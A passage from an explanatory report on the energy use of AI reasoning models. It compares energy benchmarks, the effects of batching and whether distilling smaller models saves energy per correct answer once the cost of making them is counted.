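Hardware can matter more when users need fast answers. Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the older H100 at the same limits on the delay between tokens. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%, but the results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. Under the tightest limit, spreading a model over several H100s sometimes used less energy than running it on fewer B200s. Yang and Armour's stable ranking comes from tests with no such limit, using models that fit in memory. When they kept part of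 a large model's weights in the computer's ordinary memory instead, energy per token was 1.8 to 7.2 times what they expected for a model that fit.

### Why another benchmark reports a much bigger effect

AI Energy Score is a public scheme that gives models one to five stars for the GPU energy they use on a fixed task. *AI Energy Score v2*, by Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce, added reasoning to the tasks in December 2025.

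Their results made the news because the effect was so large. Fortune (2025) reported that reasoning models used 30 times more power on average to respond to 1,000 prompts than models that couldn't reason or had reasoning switched off. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) has the same sentence with 100 in place of 30. The Star (2025) ran the article under the same title, also with the figure of 100, and put the number of models at 40. Both figures are far above 3.7.

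The project's own leaderboard gives figures for individual models. Five small ones appear both with and without reasoning, and dividing one entry by the other gives the multiple for each:

| Model | Wh per prompt, reasoning off | Wh per prompt, reasoning on | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.012 | 0.55 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.034 | 11.8 | 343 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 0.004 | 1.5 | 352 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.018 | 9.5 | 514 |
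| SmolLM3-3B | 0.018 | 12.8 | 697 |

The small models' multiples are so high that an overall average of 30, or even 100, suggests much lower multiples for the larger models.

The figures in the first column are oddly low. SmolLM3's 0.018 Wh is 66 joules, which an H100 at its 700-watt limit uses in about a tenth of a second, too little time to write a proper answer. A configuration file from the scheme's first version, hosted by Hugging Face, could explain the low figures because it sets every answer to exactly ten tokens.

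The second version may have used a different limit, but its results without reasoning look much like the old ones. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model tested in December 2025, used 21.7 Wh per 1,000 prompts, while Ministral, a model of the same size, had used 20.9 in February. Also in the February results, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview used 54.6 Wh per 1,000 prompts and Yi-1.5-34B, an ordinary model of about the same size, used 56.1, because a reasoning model that has to stop after ten tokens uses no more energy than an ordinary one of similar size.

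The result for Gemma 3 4B supports the same conclusion. The Gemma 3 models that Yang and Armour tested have no thinking mode, yet the leaderboard figure for Gemma 3 4B rises 343-fold when reasoning is "on". The most likely explanation is that the reasoning runs allowed much longer outputs, whether or not the model reasoned.

So the larger multiple probably compares a long chain of reasoning with an answer of a few words. Yang and Armour compare such a chain with a full attempt at the same problem. Even with thinking off, a model writes out a lot of working when the problem is hard. In the AIME runs from *Where Does the Energy Go?*, thinking made the model's output only 75% longer.

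The prompts differ as well. According to its documentation, AI Energy Score draws its 1,000 text-generation prompts from Wikipedia articles, web pages and chat conversations. Most have no right answer, so the results can't be converted to energy per correct answer. Reasoning can also lengthen the reply to an ordinary prompt by a larger factor, because the reply would be short without it.

The averaging methods also differ. Yang and Armour compare each model with itself, while the average in the news reports compares reasoning models with a group that includes other models, so it also reflects any differences in size between the two groups. Even for the same five models, the result depends on the method. The multiples in the table have a geometric mean of about 290 and an ordinary mean of about 390, while the total energy with reasoning on is about 410 times the total with it off.

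Batch size probably explains little of this gap, although it is the most conspicuous difference between the two projects. AI Energy Score processes one prompt at a time, which increases the energy use of long and short answers alike and so largely cancels out of the ratio between them. If anything, the ratio should be larger on a machine running full batches, since long answers also limit the batch size. Chung and colleagues used large batches and found a 25-fold average difference (1.3 Wh against 0.05 Wh), but they too compared reasoning with something much shorter, ordinary chat.

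The two multiples can therefore both be right. A multiple in the tens is about right for a service that starts sending everyday requests to a reasoning model. The 3.7 multiple is a much better guide for a user deciding whether to turn on thinking for a problem that needs working out anyway.

### One request at a time or a full machine?

Batch size greatly affects energy use. Yang and Armour tested seven of their configurations on the eight-H100 server with one request at a time. Energy per token was on average 6.6 times as high as when the server was fully loaded, because the server produced about an eleventh as many tokens per second while its GPUs drew only a third less power. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, from Microsoft, estimates that unrealistic serving assumptions overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times.

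On the leaderboard, SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, used 12.8 Wh to respond to one everyday prompt with reasoning on. That is more than eight times the energy that gpt-oss-120b, a model about forty times its size, used per correct answer on competition mathematics.

Testing one request at a time lets everybody measure in the same way, because the result doesn't depend on traffic or on how well somebody tuned the serving software. For this reason, AI Energy Score fixes the batch size at one and the type of GPU. It also averages ten runs for each model. Its ratings are meant to help buyers compare models, including proprietary ones if their developers submit results. A single request is also realistic for a person running a model on their own computer.

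This only works if models rank roughly the same at batch size one as they do in a data centre, which is doubtful. In the test by Yang and Armour, the penalty for running requests singly ranged from 2.9 to 18.5 times, so no single correction factor will work. Ma and colleagues found that dense models gain much more from batching than mixture-of-experts models, so single requests make dense models look worse than they would on a busy server. The project seems aware of the problem. A Hugging Face post on the gpt-oss models mentions further work on batching and output length. The documentation for *AI Energy Benchmarks*, a software package that can run the scheme's prompts, recommends testing through a real server to see how a model behaves in production, and warns against comparing those results with ones from a model loaded directly.

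Saturated serving is closer to how a large service works, so it's the better basis for estimating how much energy a query uses there. But real services aren't always saturated, because traffic rises and falls, some machines are kept in reserve, and users won't wait indefinitely for the next token. Yang and Armour say that their values shouldn't be assumed to hold under lighter loads. For a given model and machine, it makes sense to treat the saturated figure as close to the minimum and the single-request figure as close to the maximum.

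The measurements by Chung and colleagues come from the ML.ENERGY project. University of Michigan's *AI energy use* (2026) describes the project's open-source software and public leaderboard, which developers can use to measure and compare models. The researchers run each model at many batch sizes and look for the setting that uses the least energy within a given limit on delay. An operator can then look up the setting closest to their own.

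Their results for DeepSeek-R1 also show that a machine can fill its memory before it reaches its best energy efficiency. R1 is an open-weight reasoning model above the 400-billion-parameter limit of the study by Yang and Armour. On eight B200s, its energy per token was still falling at the largest batch that fitted in memory, and its throughput was still rising in proportion to batch size. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single B200 had nearly levelled off at a batch of about 512. Because R1 was limited by memory rather than computing power, an operator could probably lower its energy per answer further by spreading it over more GPUs.

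## Does a distilled model use less energy for the same result?

A distilled model can use less energy for the same result, depending on the problem and on which model it replaces. Researchers have measured several models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One used about a sixth as much energy per correct answer as an undistilled model twenty times its size, but another used 51 times as much as an undistilled model of its own size.

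Distillation saves energy by letting a smaller model do a task that would otherwise need a larger one. The saving disappears if the smaller model writes too much or fails too often. Distillation doesn't lower the energy a given model uses per token, because two models with the same architecture use the same energy per token under the same conditions, however they were trained.

### How a student learns to reason

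Developers usually distil reasoning by having the teacher write solutions. They collect a large set of problems, often ones whose answers a program can check, and the teacher solves each of them, writing out all its reasoning tokens. The developers may then throw away the solutions that end in a wrong answer. Finally, they train the student to reproduce the rest. If $x$ is the problem and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ are the tokens of the teacher's solution, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

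$$-\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

This sum is small when the student gives each token of the solution a high probability.

Developers can filter solutions on more than whether the final answer is correct. For the first stage of training its largest Qwen3 models, Alibaba had an earlier reasoning model write several solutions to each problem, then removed those with wrong answers, heavy repetition, obvious guesswork or a summary that didn't match the reasoning (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) reports that rewriting only the failed solutions with the correct answer in view improved results, while supplying the answer every time made results worse.

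A different method trains the student on the teacher's output probabilities. A language model chooses each token from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. In this method, the student learns to match the entire distribution, including the teacher's second and third choices. Training reduces the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical:

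$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\big)$$

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solutions itself and the teacher supplies only probabilities, so the student gets corrections on the kinds of mistakes it makes. Matching full distributions normally requires the teacher's weights, but copying solutions works with any teacher whose reasoning the developer can read.

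### From the R1 students to Qwen3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 together with six distilled models. It made these by training existing open-weight models on written solutions only. Four were from the Qwen family (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) and two from the Llama family (8 and 70 billion). *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) puts the training set at about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 other samples.

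R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). For small models, copying a teacher worked better. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison by DeepSeek in which a distilled model averaged 71.55 across benchmarks and a counterpart trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.45. The gap was much smaller in a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, at 60.71 to 58.91.

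Small models newer than the R1 students often go through a second stage of distillation. Alibaba trained its small Qwen3 models first on teachers' written answers and then on-policy, where the student learns to match a teacher's probabilities on its own answers. This took a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage process Alibaba used for its largest models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two stages for later models that also process images, and *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tests refinements of the on-policy stage. DeepSeek also trained a newer student, based on Qwen3-8B, with an updated R1 as the teacher. Long written solutions are still the main teaching material, according to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026).

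### Three effects on energy per correct answer

Comparing a student with any other model comes down to three ratios:

$$\frac{\text{student's energy per correct answer}}{\text{other model's}} = \frac{\text{energy per token ratio} \times \text{tokens per attempt ratio}}{\text{share solved ratio}}$$

A distilled model usually uses less energy per token because it is smaller, but active parameters matter more than total size. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The largest model distilled from it is dense and uses all 70 billion of its parameters. Yang and Armour ran that distilled model on eight H100s, one request at a time, and measured 33 joules per token. A mixture-of-experts model with 12 billion active parameters used 9.8 joules per token on the same machine.

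A distilled model often uses as many **tokens per attempt** as its teacher. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the six R1 students and ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same sizes and families on arithmetic, logic and everyday-judgement problems. On average, the students' reasoning was about as long as R1's. The students used roughly 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the ordinary models, even though they were more accurate (90.0% against 85.7%). The true multiple is probably a little higher, because the count includes only the students' reasoning but the ordinary models' entire output.

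The students were also worse at matching the length of their output to the difficulty of the problem. The correlation between how much a model wrote and how long the problem took people was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the ordinary models and 0.34 for the students. Hu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained R1 to write at length only where that led to correct answers, while a student that copies finished solutions learns the filler along with the useful steps.

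Training on shorter solutions can reduce this waste. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026), students trained on solutions cut to 70% of their length wrote 134 tokens per school mathematics problem instead of 189. *Compress-Distill* (2026) uses a model to rewrite the teacher's correct solutions more briefly before training. But shorter training solutions don't guarantee shorter answers, and *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) advises developers to measure the length of the student's output.

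A distilled model, or student, usually solves a smaller share of problems than its teacher. If the student uses a fifth of the teacher's energy per token but writes 1.5 times as many tokens, each attempt uses 30% as much energy. At that rate, if the teacher solves 80% of the problems, a student that solves 50% uses about half as much energy per correct answer as the teacher, but one that solves only 16% uses 1.5 times as much.

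### A student that wins and a student that loses

The clearest energy saving appears in *The Energy Cost of Reasoning* (Jin, Wei and Brooks, 2025), which compared four of the R1 students with undistilled Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. The models ran on A100 GPUs in batches of 16, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the measurements covered only GPU energy. On MATH-500, the student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.2% and used 135 Wh, while the undistilled model with 32 billion scored 45.7% and used 425 Wh. The student solved 1.8 times as many problems with 32% of the energy, so it used 17% as much energy per correct answer.

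The comparison favors distillation, though, because the undistilled models had only been pretrained, without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and work through a problem. Ordinary instruction tuning would probably have produced some of the gain. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter R1 student scored only slightly higher than an instruction-tuned model of the same size (95.5% to 94.0%), although those problems were easier and left less room to improve.

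The advantage also varied by subject. On programming, distillation raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 17% but increased its energy use per problem by 57%. Switching to an undistilled 7-billion-parameter model raised accuracy by about as much and used 40% less energy. On common-sense questions, the smallest undistilled model was more accurate than the R1 students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

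A distilled reasoning model uses far more energy per correct answer than an ordinary model on questions the ordinary model can answer right away. *EdgeReasoning* (Kubwimana and Huang, 2025) tested models on the Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices. On 150 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 got 61.7% right and used 4,206 joules per question. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B got 58.3% right and used 78 joules per question. That works out to 1.9 Wh per correct answer for the distilled model and 0.037 Wh for the ordinary one, a 51-fold difference.

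Both models have the same architecture, so the distilled model had no size advantage to offset its longer answers. The running times and speeds imply that it wrote about 1,100 tokens per question, while the undistilled model wrote about 17. The distilled model got about five more of the 150 questions right, which could easily be chance. Qwen2.5-7B, also undistilled, scored 60.8% and used 26 joules per question.

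The two results are consistent. The same Llama student scores 50.4% on AIME 2024, according to Wani and colleagues, and Llama 3.1 8B scores 10%. If its energy per token didn't rise, the student could write five times as many tokens as Llama 3.1 8B on AIME without using more energy per correct answer. On the MMLU-Redux questions, it could write only 6% more.

### The R1 students beside newer models

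The appendix to Yang and Armour's study lists all six R1 students, but gives only details such as their size, precision and release date. Their scores and energy use on the main benchmarks appear only as points in charts, so the paper doesn't provide an exact comparison with other models of similar size. It does give an energy figure for the 70-billion-parameter student, 33 joules per token.

Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, do give such figures for two of the students and the newer Qwen3-8B. They ran one request at a time on an H100, measured GPU energy and stopped the reasoning after at most 1,024 tokens. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions. Their measurements work out as follows:

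| | MATH-500 accuracy | Wh per correct answer | ARC-Challenge accuracy | Wh per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 0.95 | 94.0% | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.0% | 2.3 | 78.7% | 0.72 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13.4% | 5.8 | 78.3% | 0.81 |

Qwen3-8B is well ahead, but the token limit exaggerates its lead on mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 89.6% on MATH-500 when Jin and colleagues let it write up to 32,768 tokens. Alibaba distilled Qwen3-8B too, so the table compares an older form of distillation with a newer one and offers no evidence that undistilled models use less energy.

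Newer reasoning models do not always use much less energy. Yang and Armour compared thinking models with their predecessors of the same size and found that the newer models used 6% less energy and scored 1.3 points lower.

Dalerci and colleagues estimate that the 32-billion-parameter R1 student used 3.7 times as much energy on German public-administration tasks as Gemma 3 27B, which is not a reasoning model. The full R1 used an estimated 1.7 times as much as Mistral Large 3, a model of about the same total size. These figures are per query and do not account for answer quality.

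### Reasoning or a bigger model?

Instead of generating long reasoning traces, a developer could use the same computation for a larger model that answers directly. *Scale or Reason?* compares these two options. Boizard and colleagues had one teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer every prompt twice, once with its reasoning mode off and once with it on. They trained some students on the direct answers, which is ordinary instruction tuning, and others on the answers with reasoning. The students were Qwen2.5 models at five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and were evaluated on 18 benchmarks.

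Students that reasoned outscored instruction-tuned students of the same size in 28 of 40 comparisons. On open-ended mathematics, where the model has to produce its own answer, a 3-billion-parameter student with reasoning scored 55.4, compared with 53.6 for a 14-billion-parameter student without it. But the reasoning traces were 5 to 20 times as long as the direct answers. When Boizard and colleagues compared students at equal compute, meaning the same number of arithmetic operations, the larger instruction-tuned models usually did at least as well as the smaller reasoning ones.

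Reasoning was worth its compute when the task was open-ended and the student had at least 7 billion parameters. The format of the question mattered more than its subject. Reasoning made outputs about 7 times as long on open-ended tasks but 10 to 15 times as long on multiple-choice ones, probably because a direct answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short. On multiple-choice programming questions, a reasoning student with 3 billion parameters needed ten times as much compute per answer as an instruction-tuned student with 7 billion parameters and similar accuracy.

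These results are clearer for running the models than for training them. The paper first reports that no reasoning student matched an instruction-tuned one with the same training compute, but later ranks reasoning students with 7 billion parameters or more among the best for their training compute on open-ended tasks.

Boizard and colleagues calculated the number of operations but did not measure energy. Comparing reasoning with direct answers at equal compute probably makes reasoning look better than comparing them at equal energy would. This is because a direct answer does a larger share of its operations in prefill, which takes less energy per operation than decode, and because the late tokens of a long trace use more energy than the early ones.

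A compromise is to mix the two kinds of training data. When 25 to 50% of the shuffled examples contained reasoning, student models improved at mathematics but kept their answers short. Above 50%, they switched to writing long reasoning by default, and the saving disappeared.

### Why small students fail at length

In *Scale or Reason?*, wrong answers were longer than right ones at every model size, about twice as long for the smallest student and about 1.5 times as long for the largest. Small students often followed dead ends or restated the problem without making progress. They also failed more often, so long wrong answers made up a larger share of their output.

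The effect on tokens per correct answer is easy to calculate. If a right answer takes $L$ tokens, a wrong one takes $r$ times as many and the student solves a share $a$ of the problems, then

$$\text{tokens per correct answer} = L\left(1 + r\,\frac{1-a}{a}\right)$$

On open-ended mathematics, the 0.5-billion-parameter student solved 22.4% of the problems, which gives about 7.9$L$ tokens per correct answer. The 14-billion-parameter student solved 74.7%, which gives about 1.5$L$. Jin and colleagues found that correct answers were about equally long across model sizes, so if $L$ is the same for both students, the smaller one writes about five times as many tokens per correct answer. The larger student has 28 times as many parameters, so the smaller one may still use less energy per correct answer, but it leaves more than three quarters of the problems unsolved.

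Limiting the length of a student's answers could reduce the energy spent on long failures. Jin and colleagues estimated that a limit of about 13,000 tokens would save 14% without lowering accuracy. But when Boizard and colleagues tested length limits on their students, the loss of accuracy cancelled out the savings.

Long reasoning can also be poor training data for a small model. In *Scale or Reason?*, the smallest student did worse on all four groups of tasks, including mathematics, when trained on mathematical reasoning than when trained on direct answers. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* cites other work in which small students learned better from short solutions.

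### Testing the larger claims

Wani and colleagues make a much stronger case for distillation. They calculate that creating a distilled 8-billion-parameter model takes over 2,000 times less compute than training its ordinary counterpart, and conclude that distilled models can reason as well as ordinary models ten times their size.

The 2,000-fold figure compares the extra training of an existing 8-billion-parameter model with the training of one from scratch. It does not cover the use of the model, and it leaves out the training of both the existing model and the teacher. The "vanilla" counterpart is Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba also produced by distillation.

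Wani and colleagues' accuracy figures support the claim about size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student scores 50.4% on AIME 2024 and 49% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 22.5% and 46.7% for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. *Scale or Reason?* also reports that small reasoning students outperformed much larger instruction-tuned models. Wani and colleagues also argue that students inherently need fewer resources to run because they are smaller, but they did not measure inference energy or count the tokens in the answers.

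The output lengths from *Scale or Reason?* allow a rough test. Suppose that energy is proportional to parameters times tokens, and that the student writes 7 times as much as the 70-billion-parameter model on AIME, which is open-ended, and 10 to 15 times as much on GPQA, which is multiple-choice. The student's energy per correct answer, relative to the larger model's, would then be

$$\text{AIME: } \frac{8}{70} \times 7 \times \frac{22.5}{50.4} \approx 0.36 \qquad \text{GPQA: } \frac{8}{70} \times (10 \text{ to } 15) \times \frac{46.7}{49} \approx 1.1 \text{ to } 1.6$$

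The student would use almost two thirds less energy on competition mathematics and somewhat more on the science questions. The multiples come from other models and tests, so the exact values are unreliable, but they illustrate how longer answers can cancel out a ninefold difference in size.

### Small proprietary models

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have described distilling smaller models from larger ones, but anyone can download those smaller models and measure their energy use. Among proprietary models, the clearest statement about distillation comes from Elsworth and colleagues at Google, who write that the company distils its lighter Gemini Flash models. To calculate the energy use of those models, an outsider would also need to know their active parameters, their typical output length and how Google serves them. The statement also isn't evidence about other companies' small models.

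A low price doesn't show that a company distilled a model. A developer can train a small model directly on ordinary data, or build a mixture-of-experts model with few active parameters. It can serve any model more cheaply by using FP8 weights or processing requests in larger batches. It can also accept a lower profit margin to attract customers. And some distilled models are expensive to run, such as the dense 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

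## When does distillation save more energy than it costs?

Distillation saves energy overall only if the distilled model uses less energy per answer than the model it replaces, and is used enough to make up for the energy spent making it. Estimates of this break-even point range from about 40,000 tokens to several billion, and some distilled models never reach it.

### What it takes to make a student

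When a student learns from written solutions, the teacher first has to generate them, which for reasoning can take thousands of output tokens per problem from a large model, including tokens for solutions the developer later discards. When a student learns from output probabilities, the teacher has to process the training text, either once, if the developer stores the results, or each time the student goes through it. A full set of probabilities takes up a lot of space, so developers may store only the top 20 or 100 candidates for each token. In on-policy distillation, developers can't store the results in advance because the teacher has to score the student's new answers throughout training.

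The student's training and evaluation add to this, as do any runs the developer abandons. The total varies widely. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes a very small run, which trained a 32-billion-parameter student on 920 solutions using 16 GPUs for a few hours. At 400 watts each, those GPUs would use about 6 kWh per hour.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports figures for a much larger project, the open-weight Olmo 3 family. The final run that trained the 7-billion-parameter model on written reasoning used an estimated 2,894 kWh across the data centre, or about 1,390 kWh for the GPUs alone. Experiments and failed runs used 93% of the GPU hours for this kind of training, about 13 hours for every hour of a final run. Generating synthetic training data for the whole family emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than all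 the final training runs combined (647 tonnes).

### One pipeline from end to end

In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) measured the energy used by each stage of distillation separately. They trained OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, each in three ways: directly on existing datasets, on answers from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, and on the teacher's stored probabilities. The datasets covered instruction following, mathematics and programming. Everything ran on a single H100 GPU, and training stopped when the student no longer improved. The energy figures combine GPU readings with an estimate for the CPUs, and exclude cooling. The quality score averages five benchmark results, each divided by the teacher's, so a score of 1 means the student matched the teacher on average.

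| Student and training method | Teacher's work (kWh) | Student training (kWh) | Total (kWh) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, direct | 0 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 0.69 |
| 1 billion, written answers | 10.6 | 5.4 | 16.7 | 0.71 |
| 1 billion, probabilities | 11.0 | 5.2 | 16.9 | 0.70 |
| 7 billion, direct | 0 | 18.5 | 19.5 | 0.90 |
| 7 billion, written answers | 10.6 | 16.6 | 28.3 | 0.79 |
| 7 billion, probabilities | 11.0 | 16.4 | 28.4 | 0.78 |
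| 13 billion, direct | 0 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 0.99 |
| 13 billion, written answers | 10.6 | 28.7 | 40.7 | 0.85 |
| 13 billion, probabilities | 11.0 | 30.1 | 42.5 | 0.82 |

The totals include data preparation and evaluation, which used 0.7 to 1.5 kWh. The teacher used the same amount of energy whatever the student's size, so its share of the total was almost two thirds for the smallest student but only about a quarter for the largest. Distilled students needed fewer training steps, but this saved at most 4.5 kWh, less than half of what the teacher used.

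A developer can spread the energy used by the teacher over several students, or over repeated training runs for one student, by reusing the teacher's answers or probabilities. Lambert and Luccioni calculate that distillation then matches the energy of direct training after about 10 runs for the smallest student, 5 or 6 for the middle one and 2 to 4 for the largest. But distillation barely improved the smallest student's quality and made the other two clearly worse. Much of the loss came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on which the 7-billion-parameter model scored 69 after direct training and 55 after either kind of distillation. On school mathematics, its distilled versions scored slightly higher, with 76 and 77 against 74.

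Two features of the experiment probably make distillation look worse than it would elsewhere. First, the mathematics and programming datasets come from Open-R1, a project that collects solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1. The "direct" students therefore also learned from a teacher, but the experiment does not count that teacher's energy use. Second, the 32-billion-parameter teacher ran inefficiently. It used 10.6 kWh to answer roughly 7,000 prompts in at most 1,024 tokens each, or more than 5 joules per token, while a busy server can run a model of that size on well under 1 joule per token. On the other hand, a teacher that wrote full reasoning traces would generate many times more tokens than this one did.

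### The break-even point

If a student uses less energy per token than the model it replaces, and the two write equally long answers of equal quality, the calculation is simple:

$$\text{tokens to break even} = \frac{\text{extra production energy in joules}}{\text{energy saved per token in joules}}$$

Lambert and Luccioni measured 0.27 joules of GPU energy per token for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.68 for the 7-billion and 1.44 for the 13-billion. Using the smallest model in place of the middle one therefore saves 0.41 joules per token. Distilling the smallest model took about 10 kWh, or 36 million joules, more than training it directly. The break-even point is

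$$\frac{36{,}000{,}000}{0.41} \approx 88 \text{ million tokens}$$

Distillation saves more energy than it uses after 8,800 reasoning answers of 10,000 tokens each. A service that generates a million such answers a day would reach that number in 13 minutes, while someone who asks 20 questions a day would need over a year.

The result holds only if the student is an acceptable substitute for the larger model, and in this experiment it wasn't. The distilled 1-billion-parameter models scored 0.70 and 0.71, compared with 0.90 for the directly trained 7-billion-parameter model. The distilled 7-billion-parameter models scored 0.78 and 0.79, compared with 0.99 for the directly trained 13-billion-parameter model. Because no distilled model matched the next size up, the usual energy saving from replacing a larger model with a smaller one is lost. A student also uses no less energy per token than a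 directly trained model of the same size.

The extra production energy also depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. The 10 kWh in the example is the difference between two ways of making the small model. If the alternative is to train the 7-billion-parameter model directly, which takes 19.5 kWh, distilling the small model saves energy from the start. If the larger model already exists, all 16.9 kWh of the distillation count as extra, and the break-even point rises to 148 million tokens.

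Distillation can look even more efficient when the alternative is reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the GPU hours behind the tenfold saving that Alibaba reported for Qwen3 as 1,800 for on-policy distillation and 17,920 for reinforcement learning. The distilled model scored 74.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 67.6% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. A developer who chooses distillation over reinforcement learning in this case has no extra training energy to recover.

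At the scale of Olmo 3, breaking even takes many more tokens. Suppose training a 7-billion-parameter student uses 1,390 kWh of GPU energy, as much as Morrison and colleagues' final run, and the student replaces an existing 13-billion-parameter model, saving 0.76 joules per token. It breaks even after 6.6 billion tokens. If experiments and failed runs add energy in proportion to their GPU hours, the total rises to about 92 billion tokens, or 9 million answers of 10,000 tokens. This excludes the energy used by the teacher. A popular service could reach that total quickly, but a specialised model with a few hundred users might not reach it before a newer model replaces it.

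### Should the student carry the teacher's training?

The calculations so far leave out the energy used to train the teacher, which can outweigh everything else. Morrison and colleagues' figures imply that training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model used about 725,000 kWh of GPU energy. If training the teacher in the 88-million-token example had used that much, and all of it were counted against its one small student, break-even would move to 6.4 trillion tokens.

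In *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues (2026) argue that a student model's footprint should include the teacher's work during distillation but not the teacher's original training. They compare this to recycled aluminium, where a manufacturer counts the energy used to reprocess the metal but not the emissions from the original smelting. Their rule avoids counting the teacher's training twice and rewards developers for reusing an existing model. They also describe the opposing view that the student should perhaps inherit some of the training emissions, because the teacher provides both a model for users and a "training subsidy" for the student.

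The aluminium comparison works well for a teacher with many users of its own, since its developer would have trained it anyway, but badly for one trained only to make students. In that case, the energy used to train the teacher is part of the energy needed to make the students. If it isn't counted there and nobody else uses the teacher, it will be missing from every per-answer figure.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, which compared distillation with ordinary pretraining for models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When the teacher already existed or would serve several students, distillation produced better students for the same compute, up to a compute limit that rose with student size. When a single student needed a new teacher, training the student directly was better. The study measured compute rather than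 energy and didn't cover reasoning.

One compromise is to assign each student a share of the energy used to train its teacher. Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026), in *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?*, assign all of it to a student if the teacher exists only for that student, an equal part if several students share the teacher, and none if that energy is treated as already spent. The share affects a choice between a student and a small model trained without a teacher, but not a choice between a student and its own teacher, because both of those require training the teacher.

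### What batching did to translation

Attieh and colleagues applied this accounting to machine translation. They distilled a 209-million-parameter model into students with 65 million and 16 million parameters, for translation from English into Icelandic, Hindi and Spanish. They calculated how many tokens a student had to translate before its total carbon emissions fell below the teacher's.

When the models processed one sentence at a time, distillation broke even on energy after 37,000 to 2.2 million tokens, depending on the student, language and method. The low end is less text than a novel contains. With batching, which was tested for Icelandic, distillation broke even after 285 million to 3.75 billion tokens. For one of the 16-million-parameter students, batching raised the figure about 650-fold or more, from 439,000 tokens to at least 285 million.

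Batching raises the break-even point because it lowers the teacher's emissions per token as well as the student's. The student then saves fewer emissions per translated token, while the emissions from making it stay the same. The break-even point didn't rise steadily with batch size, so an operator would have to measure it under the service's actual conditions.

These carbon figures don't convert directly into energy because the models ran in Finland on very clean electricity and the totals include a share of the emissions from making the GPU. Under the study's assumptions, an hour of inference on a card drawing 300 watts accounts for about 12 grams of carbon dioxide from electricity and 17 from manufacturing. The break-even points therefore depend heavily on how long each model occupies the hardware, as well as on how much power it draws.

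In a smaller test with language models, Attieh and colleagues distilled Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters into one with 0.6 billion. They left the teachers' training out of the calculation. Distillation broke even after 8.7 to 13.2 million tokens, but the student translated worse than its teacher in seven of the eight cases.

Attieh and colleagues write that these volumes need fresh estimates for every other task. Their method can be used for reasoning, but with new numbers. Two models translating the same sentence produce about the same number of tokens, while a reasoning student may produce many more than the model it replaces. A slightly worse translation may also still be useful, whereas a wrong answer to a reasoning problem may be worthless. Batching would probably shift the break-even point less for reasoning, because long traces limit batch size. Each answer also contains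 thousands of tokens, so a service reaches a given number of tokens with fewer requests.

### When students write more or fail more

To allow for longer answers and more failures, the calculation has to count completed tasks instead of tokens. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) does this in money for agents, dividing the one-off cost of the teacher's demonstrations by the saving per task. For energy per correct answer, the equivalent is

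$$\text{correct answers to break even} = \frac{\text{extra production energy}}{\dfrac{e_L T_L}{a_L} - \dfrac{e_S T_S}{a_S}}$$

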